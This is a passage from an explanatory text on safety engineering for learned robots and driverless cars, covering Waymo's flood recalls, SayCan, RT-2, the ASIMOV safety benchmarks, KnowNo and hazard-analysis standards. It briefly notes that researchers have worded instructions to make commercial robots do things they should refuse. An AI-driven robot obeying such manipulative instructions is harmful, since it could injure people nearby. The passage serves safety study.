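Developers can reduce shift by collecting data where the robot will work. Physical Intelligence reported that, for another model, π0.6, adding data from its partner Weave to the early training halved the number of times people had to step in during a full load of laundry and cut missed grasps by 42 per cent. This works for laundry because towels and shirts turn up every day, but it works less well for things that almost never happen.

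### The long tail

If engineers plot how often a machine meets each kind of situation, from most to least common, the graph is usually tall on the left, with a long, low part stretching to the right. That low part, called the long tail, consists of many kinds of situation that are each very rare. Together they can account for most of the remaining risk, as a worked example with invented numbers shows.

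A fleet of driverless taxis covers 100 million miles a year. It meets ten common kinds of dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each kind arises once every 1,000 miles, so the fleet meets a million of these situations a year. The developers have trained and tested the software thoroughly for them, so it fails in one in a million, or about once a year.

There are also 10,000 rare kinds of situation that each arise once every 100 million miles. The fleet meets each kind about once a year, making 10,000 rare encounters in total. The software has had little or no training for them, so it fails in one in a hundred, or about 100 times a year. Rare situations therefore cause 99 per cent of the failures, although they make up only 1 per cent of the dangerous encounters.

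Fixing the rare situations one at a time would achieve little. Each fix would prevent one failure per century, so the developers would need about 5,000 fixes to halve the total. Testing wouldn't give them a complete list of situations to fix either. A million-mile test drive would encounter about 100 of the rare situations, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of encountering any particular one.

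The result depends heavily on how many rare kinds of situation there are and how often the software fails in them, and nobody knows either number for a real city. If what the software learned from common situations cut its failure rate in rare ones to one in 10,000, the rare situations would cause only one failure a year, the same as the common ones. This possibility is a good argument for learning, because a learned component may respond sensibly to something it has never seen, whereas a rule written for pedestrians does nothing about a backwards pickup. But developers can't confirm that the component will do so by testing it in common situations.

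Waymo's recalls show how varied situations on the road can be. Besides the towed pickup, the company recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA because some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded back its stop sign. Fixing the school-bus problem is unlikely to help with towed pickups. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips would occur about once a fortnight.

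### The flooded-road recall

Flooding is uncommon on most streets, but it is foreseeable. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. No one was injured, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo reported that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A software defect affects every car that runs the software, unlike a badly made part, which may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

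The car slowed down, so its software had evidently detected the water, but the failure could have been in either perception or planning. A camera shows only the surface of a flood, while the danger depends on the depth and the current. Perception may have wrongly classified the water as shallow, in which case slowing down was a reasonable response. If its output instead marked the depth as unknown, the planner mishandled that uncertainty by not stopping the car.

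The car may also have detected the water too late. At 40 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and about 40 metres if a wet road halves its grip. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which would fit equally well with late detection or with a planner that avoids stopping in fast traffic because the car behind might hit it. The phrase "proceeded at reduced speed" is weak evidence that the car had room to stop but continued.

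The form does not answer the question, because Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank and gave no depth, detection distance or confidence score. Waymo gave more detail about a separate recall over construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software changes that improve the recognition of construction zones and give them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, so the changes addressed both recognition and decision. Waymo began returning to freeways in June, but in November California barred its taxis from them because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles.

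Waymo's interim remedy for flooding was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduces the number of floods a car encounters but doesn't change how it responds to one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

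Nine days later, more than four inches of rain fell on part of Atlanta in about two hours. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty taxi got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers activated (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). The weather limits failed because they depended on knowing about the flood in advance. Many human drivers had no warning either, and the water completely submerged several ordinary cars.

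A journalist riding in another Waymo that afternoon told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the car had entered one flooded road at normal speed (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). She said it later got stuck under a bridge after taking the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane were getting through. If she judged the speed correctly, her car behaved differently from the one in San Antonio, which slowed down. This suggests that the software either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless, though only the car's logs could show which.

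Waymo's cars also make the opposite mistake. In early May, one blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that drivers in the next lane had no trouble passing (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). If Waymo only made its cars more likely to stop for water, it would prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio, but the cars would block more streets. To reduce both mistakes, the cars would need to estimate the water's depth more accurately.

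The same problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when a storm brought the heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet, but at least five cars still stopped on flooded streets, according to the mayor, cited in *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026). One passenger's car sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved it remotely. Some of the cars may have stopped because the software correctly detected that the water was too deep, but they still blocked traffic.

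Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at four in the morning on 23 November, before the next storm. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentions the tighter weather limits and the software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on, but no final remedy. Suspending the service keeps the cars out of floods that forecasters can predict. In May, the Atlanta newspaper had asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer.

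## Taking instructions in natural language

An engineer gives a factory robot a new job by writing a new program. The owner of a household robot usually can't program, and a menu of tasks would soon become too long to use. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes 551 short skills for a robot in an office kitchen, such as "pick up the can", involving only 17 objects. Most useful jobs need several skills in a row, and 551 skills can form about 92 billion different sequences of four. Nearly all are useless, but nobody could pick out the useful ones beforehand and list them in a menu.

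People can instruct a robot much more easily in everyday language, for example by saying that they have spilled a drink and need help. But a request can be worded in so many ways that nobody can write complete rules for interpreting it, just as nobody can for recognising a pedestrian. Developers therefore use language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next.

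### Choosing among fixed skills

A language model's training text contains a lot about spills but nothing about a particular robot. The model might suggest a vacuum cleaner that isn't in the room or that the robot can't use. Ahn and colleagues at Google addressed this in a system called SayCan, which limited the language model to a list of skills the robot had already learned.

SayCan gives each skill two probabilities. If *i* stands for the instruction, *k* for a skill and *s* for the current state of the robot and its surroundings, the language model estimates P(*k* | *i*), the probability that the skill is a sensible next step. A second learned component, called a value function, estimates from the camera image the probability that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

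P(*k* | *i*) × P(success | *s*, *k*).

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9, because the robot can't pick up something it can't see. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge. SayCan then adds this step to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" is the best option.

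Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and asked three people to judge each result. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the instructions and completed 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 81 per cent but completed only 60 per cent. Without the value function, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent. The robot completed only 47 per cent of long requests in each kitchen.

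SayCan also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". This mistake is worrying because the robot may do exactly what the person ruled out. Ahn and colleagues found that the system handled such requests better if the language model first generated an explanation of what the user wanted.

The value function estimates whether a skill will succeed, not whether it is safe. If the robot is holding a metal bowl in front of an open microwave, "put the bowl in the microwave" would probably get a high score because the robot can easily do it.

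### From words to movements

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) dropped the list of skills in *RT-2*. They took models that answer questions about pictures in text and trained them to write robot movements as text too. Each movement is a string of eight whole numbers that specify how far the gripper should move and turn in each direction, how far it should open, and whether the task is finished. The model receives a camera image and an instruction and writes eight numbers, the robot moves slightly, and the process repeats with a new image. This made RT-2 one of the first vision-language-action models.

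The training data combined pictures and text from the web with demonstrations that 13 robots had provided over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues hoped that the model would learn what words mean from the web and how to move from the demonstrations. They ran about 6,000 trials and compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that had learned from the same demonstrations but did not start from a model trained on web pictures and text:

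| Type of test | RT-1 | RT-2, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% |
| New kinds of instruction | 17% | 60% |

The web data made no difference to familiar tasks but more than tripled success with new kinds of instruction. RT-2 did best when it had to move something to a symbol, such as a can to a picture of a heart, succeeding in 82 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 46 per cent of trials that required reasoning and 48 per cent of trials with requests about nutrition, such as "get me a healthy snack".

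RT-2 did not learn any new movements from web data. It did poorly at folding a towel and wiping with one, and it had trouble grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle. A robot that can identify a kettle but can't reliably grasp it by the handle could be more dangerous than one that doesn't respond to the word "kettle".

The largest version of RT-2 was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced only one to three movements a second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.5 to 1.5 metres between movements, so the model could not be the robot's only protection against hitting people. During robot tasks, the software also restricted RT-2's output to valid movement numbers. This prevented meaningless commands to the motors, but it also meant that RT-2 could output only a movement or a signal that the task was finished, not an objection to an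 instruction or a question about it. Brohan and colleagues also tried a version that wrote a short plan in words before each movement, which an engineer could read.

Current systems often combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a set of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to the user, plans the steps and checks whether each one has worked. A separate vision-language-action model moves the robot. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin.

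According to Parada, these robots can work for several minutes and make hundreds of decisions in a single task. This makes it important for them to notice their own mistakes. If a robot can't correct its mistakes and gets each decision right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a task of 200 decisions without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time.

Both approaches are still developing quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, cites a newer Google robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from 17 November. *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model with 552 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as the largest RT-2. General-purpose language models have also become better at directing robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a system built on π0.5, the model tested in unfamiliar homes, and entered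 in a simulated housework competition. For 14 of the tasks, its developers handed control to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because Astra could solve some that their own model could not.

### What a command leaves out

"Put the bottle away" is a harmless request if the bottle contains water. If it contains bleach, it shouldn't go next to the fruit juice or in a low cupboard, which may be within a toddler's reach. The person giving the instruction probably won't mention this, because another adult would know it. The robot's movements may be almost identical in the safe and dangerous cases, so an engineer can't tell the cases apart by looking at speeds and forces.

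*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem semantic safety, which covers the many common-sense constraints that apply in everyday places and are hard to list completely. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Limits on force and speed can prevent a robot from hitting anyone hard, but they won't stop it from serving someone food they are allergic to.

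Context can also change whether an instruction is acceptable. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. This may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Engineers analysing an ordinary machine can go through its list of commands and ask what could go wrong with each. A robot that accepts any sentence has no such list, and even if it had one, the engineers would have to consider each sentence in every situation where someone might say it.

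A robot can mishear a request, misunderstand it, or correctly understand a harmful request and carry it out. For example, when a woman says "bring me my tablets", the robot might hear "tablet" and bring her computer, or hear the words correctly but bring her husband's blood-pressure tablets. If her five-year-old son asks for the tablets, the robot might understand exactly which box he wants and bring it to him.

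The robot can catch the mishearing by repeating the words back. It can catch the misunderstanding only by describing the box it is about to fetch, because it heard the words correctly. Neither check helps with the woman's son, who will confirm both the words and the box, so the robot has to refuse him. A robot can therefore become better at following instructions without becoming safer. It will bring the woman the wrong tablets less often, but unless it also learns when to refuse, it will more often bring her son the tablets he asks for.

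The success rates for SayCan and RT-2 don't reflect errors from mishearing, because both systems received their instructions as text. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can take sound directly, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Such a model doesn't have to produce a transcript first, so engineers may find it harder to tell afterwards whether it misheard an instruction or misunderstood it. People can also word instructions to make a robot do something it should refuse, and Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated this on commercial robots.

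### Testing a model's judgement

Testing a robot's judgement with real hazards could injure people, so Sermanet and colleagues created ASIMOV, a set of questions about pictures and written situations. A typical question describes a scene and an instruction and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. In one, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the rubbish.

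The picture questions began as ordinary photographs of homes and offices, to which an image generator added a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. A language model then wrote several contexts for each picture and a mixture of good and bad instructions. Other questions came from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, including one about a child whose mother mistakenly gave her a teaspoon of synthetic dye. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, of which people labelled 1,140.

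The score is the share of answers that match the human labels. The best result was 84.3 per cent, so the model disagreed with people on about one question in six. A robot in an ordinary kitchen should do better, because the benchmark deliberately concentrates on hazards. But like any overall error rate, the score gives the same weight to refusing a harmless request as to agreeing to a dangerous one.

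The model reached 84.3 per cent with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that it reads before each question. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model write the rules from the hazards it had generated, and these did better than rules written by people or no rules. They also had a language model find situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer and reword the rule. For example, a rule against ever injuring a human would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model reworded it to require the robot to minimise harm. This raised the agreement of one constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

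People can read these rules and edit them to suit where a robot works. A factory might add a rule that robots must freeze when anyone is near, though the same rule would make a hospital robot useless. But the rules don't fully provide the specification that safety engineers are missing, because a learned model still decides whether each rule applies. For example, one generated rule is that the robot should avoid putting its fingers in small gaps. An engineer can't verify that the robot will follow this rule, because the robot must first recognise the gap. Salay and colleagues' rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall is easier to check, because ordinary code can apply it.

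ASIMOV has weaknesses as a test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the situations, so they may reflect what that model already handles easily. Sermanet and colleagues found that a model could often answer the automatically generated picture questions without using the picture, so they added 159 instructions by hand, including "place paper under this" and "place finger under this", where the answer depends on what "this" is.

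A more basic problem is that answering safety questions correctly doesn't ensure that a robot will act safely. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that a robot's actions can immediately change the risks around it. A model may correctly answer that a pan of boiling water is dangerous near a child, but the robot may still leave the pan's handle sticking out over the edge of the stove while it looks for a spoon.

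The next version addressed part of this. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added videos and asked models to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury. They also tested whether models obey the limits of a particular robot, for example by pointing only to objects it is allowed to lift. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into service, summarises the results. Models did better with text than with video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Smaller models that can run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in data centres, so a robot that has to work without an internet connection may have to rely on poorer judgement.

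A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada explains that it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions proposed by the model that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These abilities are closer to what a robot needs at work. But as *ARC* points out, such a test doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what it may do in a particular place.

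Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model so far in following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. Google DeepMind developed both the model and ASIMOV-Agentic, so outside tests would be more convincing. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes an outside test in which researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University concluded that robots running on popular AI models were unsafe for general use in the real world. That was eight months before Gemini Robotics 2 came out, so the test doesn't show whether the newer model has the same problems.

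Google DeepMind, however, tells customers in the model card not to use Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport, or anywhere else that safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Taken literally, this could rule out carrying hot coffee through a home with a toddler, though a company's lawyers might want such wording for any new model. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The Next Web judged in *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that robots across the industry were still far from ready for the home.

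### Asking instead of guessing

A robot can ask for clarification when it is unsure what someone means. But language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the robot needs a reliable way to determine when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system designed to do this. In the paper's main example, someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

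KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The language model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps the options above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose. With a threshold of 0.2, if the plastic bowl scored 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot would ask which to use. If they scored 0.9 and 0.05, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

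Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations with known correct answers and used them to set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85 per cent, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the correct option on the list at least that often in new situations of the same kind. This works even if the language model's probabilities are badly wrong, although the robot will then ask more often.

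Researchers tested KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85 per cent. The table compares it with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method. The simpler method takes the language model's probabilities at face value and adds options, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a set level.

| Method | Chose a correct step | Completed the task | Asked for help |
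|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing steps with less help than the simpler method needed, but it still asked for help in 67 of every 100 trials. It chose correctly in 25 more of every 100 trials than it would have without asking, so it asked between two and three questions for each wrong choice it prevented. In another experiment, the robot had to sort toy food over several steps and asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

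Ren and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous instructions, so a robot at home would probably ask less often than in the tests. But they assumed people always answer correctly. Someone who has to answer a question for most requests may start tapping the first option without reading it, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also depends on the software correctly identifying the objects in the room and on the robot being able to carry out the chosen step. The drop from 87 to 76 per cent in the table comes from failures after the robot had chosen correctly.

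An 85 per cent target also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a can in the wrong recycling bin or sets fire to the microwave. KnowNo deals only with misunderstanding, so if the five-year-old asks for tablets and the robot finds two boxes, it will ask him which one he wants without checking whether either is safe to give him.

### Would a fixed list of commands be safer?

A designer could avoid many of these problems by giving the robot a fixed list of commands. Engineers could then analyse the hazards of each command and test it in advance. This fits Salay and colleagues' advice to write conventional code for anything that can be fully specified. If "put the metal bowl in the microwave" isn't on the list, nobody can ask for it by accident. Putting the list in an on-screen menu would also eliminate mishearing.

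The usual reply is that people wouldn't be able to use such a robot for much, and SayCan's results offer some support. Ahn and colleagues tested software that matched each request to the most similar available command or sequence of commands. It completed 9 per cent of the 101 instructions and succeeded only on requests for a single skill. But the matching method was crude, and its users could say whatever they liked. People who had learned the commands, or who chose them from a menu, would have done better.

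Limiting a robot to a fixed list of commands doesn't remove the danger, because the same command can mean different things in different situations. Engineers might have tested "Bring me the bottle" thoroughly with water bottles, but when a child says it about bleach, it is just as dangerous as it would be without the list. To rule this out, the designer would have to limit each command to particular objects in particular places, which would turn the home back into a structured environment.

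Restricting what the robot can do may be more useful than restricting what people can say to it. SayCan accepts any sentence but can only carry out skills from its list. If engineers leave out a skill for turning on the stove, no request will make the robot turn it on intentionally, however the language model interprets the words. RT-2 generates movements directly instead of choosing from a list of skills, so engineers have no stove skill to leave out.

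A robot limited to a few skills can still combine them in harmful ways. With only "pick up" and "put down", it can put a soft toy on a hot stove. Designers could let people ask for harmless things in their own words and require an adult to press a button before the robot touches medicines, cleaning products or the stove. The robot would then need to recognise a box of medicine reliably, even one left in a fruit bowl.

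## Hazard analysis when nothing has broken

A robot can mistake a box of medicine for a box of sweets and hand it to a child even when its camera, computer and motors all work as built. Safety engineers find this kind of danger hard to deal with because their older methods start from a part that fails.

### Starting from a broken part

One of these methods is failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list a machine's parts, each way a part can fail, and what would happen next. For the driverless taxi's front camera, one row of the table might be "connector works loose, images stop, perception continues with lidar and radar, taxi pulls over". Another might be "lens cracks, images blur, detector misses people, taxi hits someone". Engineers then add safeguards to the rows that end in injury. The method suits a connector because it can fail in only a few ways, all familiar.

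ISO 26262 requires analyses of this kind. Salay and colleagues point out that its definition of a hazard covers only harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. So when engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability to find the integrity level, they are rating what happens after something malfunctions.

The controllability scale also assumes that someone is driving. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the standard defines controllability as avoiding harm through the driver's timely reactions. Engineers can rate every hazard of a driverless taxi as uncontrollable, but then the scale no longer separates a taxi with a good fallback from one with none. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, propose an extra four-step scale for how reliably a vehicle reaches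 a safe stop in time. Engineers would have to state the conditions for each rating, because a truck that can normally pull over can't when the hard shoulder is blocked.

A pedestrian detector fits badly into a failure table, even with a better scale. An engineer can enter "does not report a person" as the failure mode and "taxi hits someone" as the effect. If the camera connector failed, the cause would be vibration or corrosion. The detector's failure may have no such cause, because the hardware is sound and the software is doing what training made it do.

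### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, covers dangers of this kind under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. The taxi's specification is insufficient if it covers people who walk but not children on scooters. If it does cover those children but the detector often misses them at dusk, the performance is insufficient.

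An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Suppose the detector works poorly in glare. One evening the low sun shines straight into the camera (the triggering condition), the detector fails to report a child, and the taxi keeps its speed. If the child is in the road, the taxi may hit her.

ISO names machine learning as an area where hazards without a malfunction matter, and assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. It accepts that someone could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, a term ISO 26262 already uses for design mistakes. But engineers following ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, and a detector can miss children at dusk without any such departure.

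In practice, the two standards can overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies problems with cameras, radar and lidar. A light detector that loses sensitivity has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 covers it. ISO 21448 covers fog that scatters a working lidar's beam, although the taxi may receive much the same poor data in both cases. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both standards. If separate teams apply them, each may assume the other is dealing with the cracked lens.

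ISO 21448 also divides all the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the engineers** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the engineers** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. If they know that glare blinds the detector, they can add a sensor, keep the taxi off the road at sunset, or test whether the danger is already small enough. They can't list the unknown scenarios in area 3, so they can only estimate the risk from them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets a criterion they have set, and then keep monitoring vehicles in service. The criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics.

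Engineers can also search for area 3 scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents software that writes scene layouts, such as a cluttered room or a narrow passage, and runs a robot's navigation software through them in a simulator. If the robot breaks a safety limit at any point, the software flags the layout as an area 3 scenario and saves it so that engineers can repeat it. Because the scenario is now known, they can then treat it as area 2. The framework puts every layout that the robot passes into area 1, but one pass in a simulator is weak evidence about a real room with real sensors.

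### Harm from parts with no safety rating

When engineers rate a hazard QM, ISO 26262 requires no safety measures beyond ordinary good practice. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues, all at the chip company Qualcomm, argue that some people wrongly conclude a QM part can't hurt anyone.

Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car whose driver may let go of the wheel on motorways but must keep supervising. The perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM under ISO 26262, meaning that no special measures are needed. ISO 21448, however, requires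 engineers to assess the remaining risk of any such hazard if severity and controllability are both above zero, so the same event needs further investigation.

The QM rating would rise to ASIL A if roads beside motorways are common enough for E3, or if a driver with no hands on the wheel would struggle to recover (C3), so part of the problem may be an optimistic rating. The test in ISO 21448 is also easy to trigger, because it leaves out exposure at that stage, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high. Their example shows that a QM part could cause harm, but not how often one does. Still, their main point is correct. A QM rating describes how much work to do against malfunctions, and is no evidence about how often working software misjudges a road.

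### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that doesn't start from a broken part. Engineers describe a machine as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances and work out why a controller might give them. Abbaspour and colleagues list STPA, along with failure mode analysis, among the methods suitable for AI systems.

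The woman stepping out between two parked vans makes a simple example. The engineers first name the loss they want to prevent, which is the taxi injuring someone, and the hazard that leads to it, which is the taxi getting too close to a person to stop. Next they draw the control loop. The planner commands the brakes, and perception gives the planner its feedback, a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. The engineers then go through the ways in which a brake command can be unsafe:

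| Problem with the brake command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner never brakes for the woman |
| Given when it should not be | The planner brakes hard for a shadow with a car close behind |
| Too early or too late | The planner brakes only once she is in the taxi's lane |
| Too short or too long | The planner releases the brakes when the detector briefly loses her |

For each row, the analysts look for possible causes. The late command, for example, could arise in several ways. One of the vans may hide the woman until she is in the lane, while the planner treats the hidden space as empty. The detector may switch between "pedestrian" and "unknown object", while the planner waits for a stable label. Or perception may report her correctly, while the planner predicts that people at the kerb will stay there. In all three cases, every part works as designed.

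The last step is to turn each cause into a constraint, such as "the planner must not treat the space beside a parked van as empty". Suppose someone could appear 10 metres ahead, and the taxi starts braking half a second later at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but only about 8.5 from 30. Engineers can therefore satisfy this constraint by making the taxi slow down beside parked vans, without improving the detector.

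Engineers can use STPA to identify that a flickering label would be dangerous, but not to determine which people in which light will make the detector flicker, or how often. They also have to think of a cause themselves for the analysis to include it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on AI in road vehicles. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) compares its definition of AI with others. The definition in the European Union's AI Act is so broad that it could include any complicated program that follows rules. ISO/PAS 8800 covers models that produce predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This includes every learned component and some older reasoning programs, but excludes software that only applies fixed rules.

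Engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge. The engineers follow ISO 26262 for the conventional parts, assign safety requirements to the AI system, and follow ISO/PAS 8800 within that system. They could leave out ISO 21448 because the battery software has no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector would need all three standards.

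The largest addition is that engineers must link each safety requirement to a requirement on the dataset, and each dataset requirement back to safety. If the taxi must detect children at dusk, someone has to specify how many images of children at dusk the training and test sets need, and check that the sets contain them. A team that did this would probably have noticed a dataset in which only 3 per cent of the people were children. Engineers must also analyse the model and the dataset for weaknesses, test the model alone and in the vehicle, and monitor it in service. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that they should keep improving it with data from the road. If they change the model, someone has to approve it again before release.

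*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 requires its users to have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that the older standards don't provide this division for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Nolte and colleagues likewise find that engineers must trace AI requirements back to the safety of the vehicle but are given no specific method for doing so.

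The requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues derive for their motorway detector illustrate the difficulty. At least 99 per cent of answers must be correct, with no more than one wrong answer in ten hours of driving, and the software must calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as an answer, ten hours at that minimum rate contain 180,000 answers, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong ones.

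Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres for the whole vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, one wrong answer from the detector every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the vehicle would meet its target only if at most one wrong answer in a thousand led to an undesired event. The share that does depends on drivers, traffic and road layout, so engineers can't find it by testing the detector alone. The researchers offer their requirements as a proof of concept and plan to tighten them if testing shows too much risk.

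### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lights, away from any crossing. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash, includes the system's log. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

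Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour). The NTSB gives the distances for 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others in the table can be calculated from the speeds in the log.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Standing still |
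| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
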